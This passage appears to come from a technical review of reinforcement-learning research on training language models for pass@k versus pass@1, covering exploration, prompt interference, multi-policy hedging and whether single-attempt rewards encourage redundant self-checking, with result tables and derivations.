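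On cipher puzzles, the smaller model scored 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8% with pass@1 training alone. Pass@k training seems to have helped the smaller model start learning a kind of puzzle that the larger model could learn without it.

The gains also carried over to tasks outside the training set. On KORBench, another reasoning benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.5% before training, 37.7% after pass@1 training and 47.7% after pass@k training. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to conservative behaviour under pass@1 training. A simpler explanation is that the model trained on pass@k had learned more, since it also scored higher on the training tasks.

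### A modest trade-off elsewhere

Where pass@1 training works, training with a larger $k$ usually lowers single-attempt accuracy a little and raises accuracy over many attempts by more. Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on mathematics and programming with different values of $k$. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent on problems outside the training set, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, coding | Gemma 2 9B, coding | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Gemma 2 9B, MATH |
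|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 67.4 / 72.8 | 37.7 / 61.0 | 51.2 / 56.8 | 22.2 / 42.6 |
| k = 2 | 64.9 / 75.9 | 36.8 / 65.9 | 49.7 / 58.7 | 21.5 / 45.3 |
| k = 4 | 64.3 / 77.8 | 36.5 / 69.5 | 49.2 / 59.3 | 21.3 / 47.1 |
| k = 8 | 63.6 / 79.3 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.9 / 74.3 | 35.9 / 65.3 | 48.5 / 58.2 | 20.9 / 44.0 |

In every column, pass@1 falls and pass@16 rises as $k$ grows. With only two attempts, the models trained at $k=8$ scored higher than those trained at $k=1$, although on MATH the Llama model's lead was only 0.3 points. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 about as much as training at $k=8$ did and raised pass@16 less, even though Walder and Karkhanis tried several strengths of the bonus and reported only the best.

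Small differences in these results are unreliable. When a model makes repeated independent attempts, each further attempt should add less than the last. But for the Llama model trained on coding at $k=1$, the second attempt added 0.07 points and the next two together added 1.77. The standard errors are about 0.7 to 0.8 points, so noise could account for this pattern.

In the coding runs, unlike the mathematics runs, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. With a graded score, training for the best of several attempts does favour gambles in the textbook sense. The Llama model lost more pass@1 on coding (3.8 points) than on MATH (2.5 points), as a taste for gambles would predict. However, the tasks differ in many other ways, and Walder and Karkhanis do not report how widely the scores of individual programs varied.

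Matrenok and colleagues found the same trade-off with KAPPO, their method of adjusting the reward or the drift penalty for each problem. On the 2026 AIME, models trained with $k=2$ or $k=4$ usually improved less at one attempt than models trained for a single attempt, but overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The results were similar on hard programming tasks, scored by the share of tests passed. The trade-off also appeared with the version of KAPPO that samples one attempt at a time, so it probably doesn't depend on comparing attempts within a group.

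### Variety, entropy and risk

Chen and colleagues measured the variety of wrong answers on the mazes to find out whether pass@k training makes models explore more. The share of distinct answers among the wrong ones rose under pass@k training but stayed about level under pass@1 training. They interpret the pass@1 result as a sign that the model chose "safe" actions and kept giving similar answers.

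That interpretation goes beyond what was measured. A level line means that pass@1 training left the variety of wrong answers roughly unchanged, so it isn't evidence that training made the model more conservative. The measure also counts distinct answers rather than distinct methods, and two different wrong strings of moves may come from the same way of reading the maze, with a mistake in a different place.

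On the logic puzzles, entropy fell to a low level under pass@1 training, while under pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise after about 200 steps. Walder and Karkhanis also found that models trained on mathematics with larger $k$ had higher entropy and solved more of the training problems at least once. So there is fairly good evidence that pass@1 training concentrates a model's choices and that pass@k training slows this down.

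Neither entropy nor variety measures willingness to take a risk. A model can have high entropy because it phrases the same method in many ways, and it can have low entropy while always choosing a long shot. A direct test would have the model choose between two methods with the same average score but different spreads, and check whether training changes its choice. This test can't use pass/fail marks, because two methods with the same average pass rate also have the same spread.

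None of these comparisons includes a direct test of that kind with graded scores. They measure success rates, entropy and the variety of answers, mostly on puzzles and competition mathematics, and mostly with models of 10 billion parameters or fewer. Failed attempts did no harm in any of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a much larger model would behave when a failed attempt deletes a file or spends a customer's money.

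### What the control experiments rule out

Pass@k training gives part of the reward to wrong answers. To test whether this alone could explain its success, Chen and colleagues marked 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers as correct during ordinary training. Pass@1 and pass@k both got worse as the share marked correct rose, and they kept falling as training went on.

High entropy, or randomness in the model's outputs, accompanies the gains from pass@k training, but adding entropy directly doesn't reproduce them. Chen and colleagues tried entropy bonuses of three strengths. The strongest made training collapse, and the weaker ones did not match pass@k training and sometimes performed worse over time. The entropy bonuses that Walder and Karkhanis tested also did poorly.

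Reducing the weight on easy problems seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of setting the size of updates. When updates shrank gradually towards zero as the success rate rose, the training reward kept improving. Leaving out easy problems without changing anything else only delayed the plateau in reward. Moving the largest updates towards harder problems made the model leave the plateau sooner. The team describes these conclusions as preliminary, but they fit the mathematics, in which $k$ mainly changes the weight on each problem.

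In another run, Chen and colleagues pushed the emphasis further, so that it peaked at problems where one answer in 32 was right. Pass@k improved faster at first, but pass@1 improved more slowly.

### Changing k during training

If pass@k training helps a model find solutions and pass@1 training helps it use them reliably, a trainer could start with pass@k and then switch to pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then switched to $k=1$. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested.

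Chen and colleagues' results also favour pass@k training followed by pass@1 training. This order gave the highest pass@1 in all six rows of the table that includes Enigmata. On mathematics, the second stage reversed some of the gain in pass@k. For R1-Distill-7B, it raised pass@1 from 29.0% to 31.4% and lowered pass@k from 60.9% to 58.6%. Repeating both stages gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model its best scores on both measures, 25.7% on pass@1 and 54.7% on pass@k.

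Some of that advantage may come from extra training. Chen and colleagues list no run with two stages of pass@1 training, so the comparison changes the number of stages as well as the objective. They do report that performance on the mazes had levelled off under pass@1 training, so more of that training is less likely to have closed the gap there.

The benefit of switching isn't universal either, since a similar schedule for $\beta$ brought Jiang and colleagues no gain in pass@1.

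A trainer can also choose the objective for each problem instead of for each stage. Chen and colleagues mixed the two advantages so that pass@1 counted most on problems with few right answers and pass@k on problems with many. Their normalised pass@k method gives smaller updates than GRPO on every problem, and very small ones on easy problems, so the mixture keeps updates strong on hard problems and weakens them on easy ones. By their formula, with $k=4$ and one right answer in eight, the mixture gives that answer an advantage of 2.44, close to GRPO's 2.65. With six right answers in eight, each gets 0.14, compared with 0.58 under GRPO. On Enigmata, the mixture beat plain pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@8.

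Another variant ranked problems by the entropy of the model's answers. It used pass@1 for the higher-entropy half, where the model was already exploring, and pass@k for the other half. The combination performed better than either objective alone.

### Five policies instead of one

All of these methods train one policy and draw every attempt from it, so attempts often repeat an approach. Even a policy that chose evenly among five approaches would use all five in five attempts only 3.84% of the time. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) therefore trained five policies together and took one attempt from each.

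Five full copies of a language model would be expensive, so for three of their four tasks Mahajan and colleagues trained five adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, on one frozen model. For the fourth task, simple arithmetic, they used five tiny networks. They compared each set of five with a single policy trained on the same number of attempts. The table gives pass@1 and pass@5 in percent, where pass@1 for the set is the average over its members.

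| Task | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with three digits | 93.4 / 95.5 | 32.5 / 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves | 56.8 / 90.6 | 39.8 / 93.2 |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 40.9 / 74.2 | 34.6 / 80.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic word problems | 52.1 / 85.5 | 56.6 / 90.4 |

On the first three tasks, each member did worse on average than the single policy, but the five together solved more problems. The word problems were an exception, though the single policy's training on them collapsed late in two of three runs, and Mahajan and colleagues used its scores from before the collapse.

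In Sudoku, when each adapter gave only its most likely answer, 6% of the puzzles were solved by all five adapters and 44% by exactly one. Using five attempts instead of one raised the share solved by one adapter only from 35% to about 42% on average, while it raised the single policy's share from 41% to 74%. Each adapter had thus largely specialized in certain puzzles, and the hedging came from combining the adapters.

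Extra weights don't explain the gain. A single adapter five times as large scored the same 74.2% on Sudoku as one of normal size. Five adapters trained separately, with the same total computation, also did worse than five trained together. Taking one attempt from each adapter also mattered. When Mahajan and colleagues picked one of the five at random for each attempt, pass@5 fell on every task, and on three of the four it was lower than the single policy's. Five random picks reach only about 3.4 different adapters on average.

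The arithmetic task shows that policies can hedge in practice without using different methods. The model gets three digits and must combine two of them to produce the third. Three of the five policies mostly used the same operation, the remainder after division, but solved largely different problems with it. For 32.8% of all test problems, exactly one of those three policies solved the problem this way.

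The size of the gain depends on the training signal. Mahajan and colleagues got their main results by rewarding one randomly chosen right answer in each group, which isn't an exact pass@5 objective. When they used an unbiased estimate of the pass@5 gradient instead, the lead on Sudoku shrank from 6.1 points to 2.5, with a standard error of 1.3. With the original signal but eight policies instead of five, the lead was 2.2 points.

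## Why training for several attempts can lower single-attempt success

The pass@1 and pass@k objectives can't conflict on a single problem, because the pass@k gradient is just the pass@1 gradient rescaled. But across a set of problems, pass@1 sometimes falls while pass@k rises. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, by Barakat and colleagues, explains when and why this happens.

### Problems that pull against each other

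A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at others. Barakat and colleagues detect this by taking the inner product of the gradients of two problems' success rates. If it is negative, a small step along one gradient raises that problem's success rate but lowers the other's, which they call negative interference.

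Pass@1 training moves in the direction of the average of all these gradients. Barakat and colleagues give each problem an agreement score $a$, the inner product of its own gradient with that average. Raising the success rate on a problem with a negative score tends to lower pass@1 for the whole set. The mean score equals the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, so it can't be negative. When all problems are weighted equally, the positive scores therefore at least offset the negative ones.

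Pass@k replaces the equal weights with $w = k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which favours rarely solved problems. If those are also the problems with negative scores, they can take over the update. The exact condition comes from

$$\nabla\text{pass@}k\cdot\nabla\text{pass@}1 = \mathrm{mean}(w)\,\lVert\nabla\text{pass@}1\rVert^2 + \mathrm{cov}(w,a).$$

When the left side is negative, a small enough step along the pass@k gradient raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The first term on the right is never negative, so this happens only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than that term. The extra weight must therefore fall mostly on problems where a small step that raises the model's success lowers its average single-attempt success.

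Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of problems have a success rate of 0.7 and a score of +1, and the other 20% have a success rate of 0.1 and a score of −1.

| k | Weight on the easier problems | Weight on the harder problems | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.8 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.4 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 3.8 | −0.76 |

The sign changes at $k = 1 + \log 4/\log 3$, or about 2.3. The 4 is the ratio of easier to harder problems, and the 3 is the ratio of the harder problems' failure rate, 0.9, to the easier problems', 0.3. Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever all the strongly opposing problems have lower success rates than the rest, but they acknowledge that this condition may not hold. If the hard problems agree with the average, increasing $k$ does not cause this harm.

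The paper's toy example has two prompts that look almost identical to a very small model. The right answer is 0 for the easy prompt and 1 for the hard one. The model favours answering 0, so it succeeds 86% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% on the hard one. The gradients for the two prompts are almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. At $k=10$, the hard prompt has a weight of 3.88 and the easy one about 0.0000002. One large step along the pass@10 gradient raises pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. By the paper's formulas, the success rate roughly doubles to 0.21 on the hard prompt and drops to about 0.72 on the easy one.

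### Measurements on language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for the same conflict in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and computed gradients for the final hidden layer only. For the larger model, they kept 86 hard problems, with success rates below 0.10, and 464 easy ones, with rates above 0.85. Most of the hard problems had negative agreement scores, and most of the easy ones had positive scores. The average score was positive when all problems were weighted equally but negative with pass@k weights. The same change of sign occurred in the smaller model, although its set contained 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones.

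This is closer to a stress test than to ordinary training, because it leaves out every problem of medium difficulty and the reported weights match $k=32$, well above the 4 or 8 that most training runs use.

The measurements on programming exercises are weaker evidence. For a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, 5.6% of pairs of exercises in the HumanEval benchmark interfered negatively. For Llama 3.1 8B, 23.3% of pairs did in a sample of 60 exercises from the MBPP benchmark. But only one of the ten pairs listed as most strongly opposing includes a hard problem. The model solved both exercises in the top HumanEval pair in every sample. A success rate of 1 can't rise, so the true gradients for these exercises must be close to zero, and the measured conflict is probably mostly sampling noise.

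The most direct evidence comes from five runs in which Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8, using 2,000 MATH problems per run, and tested it on 500 others. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Training step | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Cosine between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
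| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Over training, pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65 points. The gradients began to conflict early and stayed in conflict while pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts. This experiment used the full test set and the parameters that training changed, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the earlier test. It still covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of $k$.

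Interference can also hold back progress on hard problems. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 problems that it had never solved and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, progress on them was faster at first but levelled off at a lower level. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related problem that was about as easy sped it up slightly. So the effect depends on what the problems have in common as well as how hard they are.

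### Telling interference from hedging

Hedging also lowers pass@1, as in the earlier example with methods A and B, even if training never damages a skill the model already has. A gradient test can't distinguish hedging from such damage, because using A more often raises success on one group of problems and lowers it on the other, which fits the definition of negative interference. The toy example of Barakat and colleagues is close to a case of hedging, since its two prompts look nearly alike but need different answers.

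Hedging unavoidably lowers pass@1 for as long as the model lacks the information to choose the right method. Other interference is a side effect of shared parameters, as when practice on hard geometry makes a model's algebra less reliable, and a larger model or a more careful update might avoid it. With graded scores, single-attempt performance can fall even when there is only one problem. In Walder and Karkhanis's example, the average score of a draw is about 0.66 under the best policy for one draw and 0.51 under the best policy for eight.

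*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses the opposite case, in which training for pass@1 lowers pass@k. In Liu's model, a policy applies the same mixture of strategies to every problem. If each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the problems, any change to the mixture that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problems. This need not happen if each strategy is the best for some problem but others can solve it too. In one of Liu's examples, three strategies are each the best on one of three problems, but the third also scores 0.96 on the other two. Shifting probability to it from the two more specialized strategies raises the average success rate without lowering the rate on any problem.

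Liu also proves that the loss disappears if every problem has its own policy. The theorem therefore applies to a model that can't match strategies to problems and so has to hedge. It also assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed, whereas real training can make a model better at carrying out a strategy. Liu's broader conclusion, that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves, depends on both assumptions.

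A researcher could distinguish the two causes by measuring, on the problems where single-attempt success fell, how often the model picks each method and how often that method then works. If the model uses coordinates less often than before but makes errors with them at the same rate, it is hedging. If it uses them as often but makes errors at a higher rate, training has damaged the skill. A second test would be to name the right method in the prompt, which should restore the lost accuracy if the model is hedging but not if the skill is damaged. Barakat and colleagues report neither test.

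There is some indirect evidence that hedging doesn't cause all of the loss in pass@1. When Walder and Karkhanis lowered $k$ to 1 partway through training, the model caught up on pass@1 and stayed ahead on pass@k. If the loss had come only from mixing methods with fixed success rates, returning to the best mixture for a single attempt would also have removed the pass@k gain.

### Why the reported losses differ

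Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Barakat and colleagues found that pass@1 fell below the starting model's level. Most other studies compare a model trained for several attempts with one trained for a single attempt, and the first can have a lower pass@1 than the second even if its own pass@1 rose during training. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, pass@k training raised pass@1 above the starting level for every model and task in the earlier table.

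The effect also depends on the test problems. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, once for pass@1 and once for pass@8. They tested both versions on held-out CodeContests problems and on TACO, another programming benchmark. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@10, in percent.

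| Test set | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, validation | 24.6 / 32.9 | 21.7 / 42.2 |
| CodeContests, test | 26.2 / 35.1 | 20.6 / 41.7 |
| TACO, easy | 29.9 / 34.5 | 29.6 / 43.2 |
| TACO, hard | 8.1 / 9.9 | 7.8 / 14.4 |

The same two trained models differed in pass@1 by 5.6 points on one test set and 0.3 points on another. Results also depended on the algorithm. With PPO and a slightly biased version of the pass@8 gradient, pass@1 was 1.6 points higher than with ordinary PPO on the CodeContests validation set, but 2.3 points lower on the test set.

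The model's starting success rate probably explains more of the difference in results than any other factor. A larger $k$ greatly improved pass@1 on Walder and Karkhanis's visual puzzles, where ordinary training stalled, but lowered it on the problems that Qu and colleagues chose because the model never solved them. Between these extremes, where ordinary training already works, pass@1 typically falls by a few points. In Barakat and colleagues' five runs, the model started with a pass@1 of 70%. At $k=8$, a problem with that success rate has a weight of 0.002, so the objective does almost nothing to prevent updates that favour harder problems from lowering it.

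Model size seems to matter mainly because it affects the success rate. Tang and colleagues found smaller differences on CodeContests with an 8-billion-parameter model than with the 70-billion one. They suggest that the small model rarely solves a problem more than once, so pass@k training seldom discards a success that pass@1 training would use. On MATH, the large model showed no clear trade-off, which they attribute to its pass@4 rate already being about 90% on the training problems.

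Longer training can worsen the trade-off between pass@8 and pass@1. In the runs by Barakat and colleagues, the first 250 steps brought about three quarters of the gain in pass@8 but little more than a third of the loss in pass@1. Stopping there would have meant more pass@8 gained for each point of pass@1 lost. They caution, however, that pass@1 may also stabilise or recover with further training.

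Pass@k training emphasizes hard problems, and training only on hard problems is the extreme case. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems lowered average benchmark scores by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points in three model settings, compared with training on the full set. Problems of medium difficulty gave the best results in all three. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned much more slowly from hard problems alone, but reached a higher pass@128 on problems that the starting model couldn't solve. That paper also finds larger gradients on easy problems, which helps explain why easy problems dominate training when all problems are weighted equally.

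### Training on problems that take several attempts

A trainer can also use repeated attempts to choose the training data without changing the objective. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) first take one answer from the model by always choosing its most likely next token, then sample eight more. Their method, GapFT, trains on problems where the first answer was wrong and at least one of the eight was right. The model learns by imitating one correct response per problem, without reinforcement learning.

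They compared this with two other ways of filling the same training budget, one using only problems the model already solved and one drawing at random from all problems with a correct response. The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning.

| Model and test | Before training | Already solved | Random draw | GapFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA 2.0 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
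| Llama-3.1-8B, ReClor | 55.4 | 61.3 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA 2.0 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B, ReClor | 48.8 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LogiQA 2.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReClor | 72.2 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 |

GapFT beat the random draw in every row, by an average of 1.6 points, but only the Mistral result on LogiQA can be distinguished from statistical noise on its own. Training on every problem with a correct response did better still, but used three to almost fifty times the budget. Qwen gained little because only about 2% of its test problems were ones it failed at first and then solved by sampling.

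To see where a change in accuracy comes from, Liu and colleagues sort the test problems by what the original model did. Let $p_G$ be the share it solved at once, $p_S$ the share it solved only by sampling, and $p_U$ the share it never solved. Then

$$\Delta\,\text{pass@}1 = p_S\,\kappa_S + p_U\,\kappa_U - p_G\,\rho_G,$$

where $\kappa_S$ and $\kappa_U$ are the fractions of the two kinds of failure that training corrects, and $\rho_G$ is the fraction of earlier successes that it breaks. For Llama on LogiQA, GapFT gained 14.6 points from the first kind of failure and 7.2 from the second, and lost 9.5 on problems the model used to solve. The random draw gained less, 12.4 and 3.9 points, but also lost less, 6.3. The last term is a direct measure of the damage to solved problems, which a single pass@1 figure hides.

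The multiple-choice format makes the gains harder to interpret. With four options, eight blind guesses include the right answer 90% of the time, and the response that GapFT imitates may be only a letter. A test on MATH, where guessing rarely works, showed a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 62.8% to 66.1% with GapFT and to 64.1% with the random draw, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

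In another test, Liu and colleagues used the answer key to select training problems that Llama had got wrong, whether or not sampling had solved them. Accuracy was 9.5 points lower than with GapFT on LogiQA and 6.9 points lower on ReClor, mostly because the model now failed more of the problems it used to solve. When they added already solved problems to both training sets on ReClor, with more training steps to cover them, the gap shrank to half a point. Keeping some easy problems in training may therefore limit the damage from emphasizing hard ones, but pass@k training with a large $k$ removes almost all the weight on easy problems.

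## Whether single-attempt rewards teach a model to over-check its answers

A reasoning model often keeps working after it reaches an answer, by repeating a calculation, substituting the result back into the equation or solving the problem another way. A natural explanation is that training for a single attempt teaches the model to make sure that attempt is correct. But $k$ is the number of separate attempts, so a link between $k$ and checking within an attempt needs its own argument.

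### What a check is worth when tokens are free

Suppose a model's first answer to a problem is right with probability $p$, and a check then repairs a share $d$ of the wrong answers. The success rate rises from $p$ to

$$p + (1-p)\,d.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $d=0.2$, the chance of a correct final answer rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The verifier marks only the final answer, so pass@1 rewards this gain in full, however long the check is. Even a check that repairs one error in a hundred raises the expected reward. A check that never changes an answer has no effect on the reward, so the objective neither encourages nor discourages it.

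Real checks also spoil some right answers. A check that spoils a share $b$ of them helps only when $b$ is below $d(1-p)/p$. At $p=0.9$ and $d=0.2$, the limit is about 2%. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that the effect varied widely between problems. After each answer, the experimenters made the model continue with the word "Wait" and estimated the new pass rate from 20 samples. On some problems the rate rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1 within a few rounds, and on others it fell or stayed the same.

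Single-attempt (pass@1) rewards don't make needless checks more common on average, even though GRPO reinforces every token of a passing answer equally and models mostly recheck once they have an answer. If checking and stopping at a given point lead to the same chance of passing, both have the same average advantage. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the two pushes cancel. Chance can still make needless checks more common, though, and nothing reverses the increase. Checking can also spread from problems where it helps to problems where it doesn't, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

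Pass@k doesn't penalize token use either. With the check, pass@k is $1-[(1-p)(1-d)]^k$, which is higher than without the check at every $k$. Only the size of the incentive changes, because pass@k gives little weight to problems that the model often solves. At $p=0.5$ and $d=0.2$, the check adds 0.10 to pass@1 but only 0.003 to pass@8. At $p=0.05$, an equally good check adds 0.19 to pass@1 and 0.55 to pass@8. Training for several attempts should therefore weaken the incentive to check easy problems and strengthen it on hard ones. It creates no incentive to drop a useless check that the model already makes.

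### When checks and attempts share a budget

The objectives can favor different amounts of checking if checks and further attempts draw on the same budget. Suppose a check uses half as much of the budget as an attempt, with $p=0.5$ and $d=0.2$ as before. A user who takes one attempt should want the check, which raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60. A user with enough budget for six unchecked attempts could instead have four checked ones, but this would lower the probability of getting at least one right answer from 0.984 to 0.974.

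The general rule is an original derivation, not a published result. Let a check cost $c$ attempts and let the budget be $B$ attempts. Without checks, every attempt fails with probability $(1-p)^B$. With checks there are only $B/(1+c)$ attempts, and they all fail with probability $[(1-p)(1-d)]^{B/(1+c)}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that checking wins if

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-d} > c\,\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

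In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.35, so retrying is better than checking. The size of the budget doesn't affect the comparison, apart from rounding to whole attempts. A new attempt is in effect a check that uses 1 unit of the budget and repairs a share $p$ of failures. The table gives the share of errors that a check must repair to match a new attempt.

| Cost of the check, in attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
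|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

By this rule, a model with a fixed budget should check hard problems more readily than easy ones, if it can find errors equally well in both. On a problem it solves nine times in ten, starting again is usually a better use of tokens than checking.

The rule assumes that attempts fail independently, that the check never spoils a right answer, and that a reliable verifier picks out the attempt that passed. If a method always fails on a problem, repeating it is useless, and any check that sometimes finds the error is worth more. If nobody can tell which of six answers is right, the extra attempts may be worth little, while a check improves the one answer the user receives.

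In ordinary pass@k training, each of the $k$ attempts can run to the same maximum length, however long the others are. A larger $k$ would therefore discourage checking in this way only if the trainer also limited or penalized the total number of tokens across all attempts.

### How often checking changes an answer

Models seldom change an answer once they have stated it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 responses from each model. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with about 94% of the 426 marks they checked. More than 90% of the time, a later answer was the same as the one before it, or both were correct. Usually, less than 2% of later answers corrected a wrong one.

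A high rate of confirmation doesn't show that the checks were needless, because Kang and colleagues also count repeating a wrong answer as confirmation. The figure therefore combines unnecessary checks of right answers with failed checks of wrong ones. Corrections were few, but they made final answers about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. By the paper's token counts, the text after the first answer took up 15% to 41% of the reasoning. A user who pays for tokens might decide that the gain isn't worth the cost, but under pass@1 the extra checking still earns a higher score.

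Rechecks of intermediate results follow the same pattern. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label each reasoning step of four models. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps were rechecks. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error, but that share depends on the sample and the labelling. When Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems for a later experiment, GPT-5 classed about 30% as necessary.

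Both studies found that models check their answers more on easier problems, which their authors consider a sign of poor judgement. The next table compares MATH500, the easier set, with the 2024 AIME for four of Kang and colleagues' models. Each cell gives the MATH500 figure first.

| Model | Answers stated per response | Tokens after the first answer | Share of all tokens | Accuracy gained after the first answer (points) |
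|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9 / 4.3 | 2,345 / 3,676 | 48% / 26% | 5.2 / 0.4 |
| Magistral Small | 9.3 / 3.9 | 5,936 / 6,424 | 63% / 34% | 3.0 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6.3 / 3.7 | 2,194 / 3,450 | 49% / 27% | 3.2 / 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 / 3.2 | 386 / 923 | 27% / 14% | 3.0 / 2.1 |

Six of the eight models produced more answers per response on the easier set but generated fewer tokens after the first answer, so their checks were more frequent but shorter.

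The last column casts doubt on the idea that models check in the wrong places. Averaged over all eight models, the text after the first answer added 3.8 points on MATH500 and only 0.6 on the AIME. Models checked most often where checking helped most, as an objective with no penalty for tokens would encourage. Some of the MATH500 gain may come from marking errors, because its answers take many forms and an automatic marker can reject a right answer in an unusual format. AIME answers are whole numbers, so such errors are less likely there.

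### What happens when models check less

Removing checks tests more directly whether they were redundant. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had stated an answer, and they stopped the reasoning there. In a second version, another small model predicted from the problem alone whether more reflection might help. If so, the reasoning continued to the third answer.

Long and colleagues interrupted only the rechecks in the model's reasoning. When a classifier detected the start of one, their system inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection of 10,000 and intervened only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary.

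The simplest intervention blocks the word "wait". Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied reflections that merely affirm what came before. They found that models give a lower probability to the opening words of these reflections, such as "Wait", than to those of other reflections. So they set the probability of "wait" to zero only when it was below a threshold. The table gives average changes for some of the models in the three studies.

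| Study | Intervention | Model | Length | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Stop at the first answer | Qwen3-8B | −30% | −3.8 |
| Kang and colleagues | Stop at the first or third answer | Qwen3-8B | −25% | −2.9 |
| Long and colleagues | Suppress all rechecks | Qwen3-8B | −12% | −1.2 |
| Long and colleagues | Suppress selected rechecks | Qwen3-8B | −9% | +0.9 |
| Long and colleagues | Suppress all rechecks | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −10% | −2.3 |
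| Long and colleagues | Suppress selected rechecks | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −7% | −0.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Block unlikely "wait" | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −14% | +0.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Block unlikely "wait" | Qwen3-32B | −8% | −0.6 |

Removing checks indiscriminately lowered accuracy in each of these cases, so not all of the checks were redundant. Removing them selectively saved roughly a tenth of the tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. Changes of less than a point are hard to distinguish from noise, since some of the test sets have only 30 or 40 problems. The results for blocking "wait" also look somewhat better than they should, because Liu and colleagues report results for each model at whichever threshold did best on those same tests.

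The budget rule gives a rough estimate of the checks' value. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B repaired 9% of its errors in the text after its first answer, net of any right answers it spoiled, using 30% as many tokens as it took to reach that first answer. At the same rate, checking with as many tokens as a new solution takes would repair 27% of the errors. Starting again would be a better use of those tokens if new attempts solved more than 27% of the problems that the first attempt got wrong, and if a verifier could recognise the successes. On MATH500 the threshold is 69%. The model's average success rate doesn't show which option is better, because first attempts fail mostly on problems where a second attempt is also likely to fail.

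Penalizing longer answers during training can remove much of a model's redundant reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested EfficientReasoning, an existing method that gives longer correct answers a smaller reward. A mild penalty shortened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 40% on average, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.6%. A penalty eight times as large shortened them by 50% but cut accuracy to 55.9%. The mild penalty didn't eliminate affirming reflections. Answers became longer on 6% of the MATH500 problems, often because the model reached a solution faster and then spent more time affirming it.

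### What reinforcement learning does to checking

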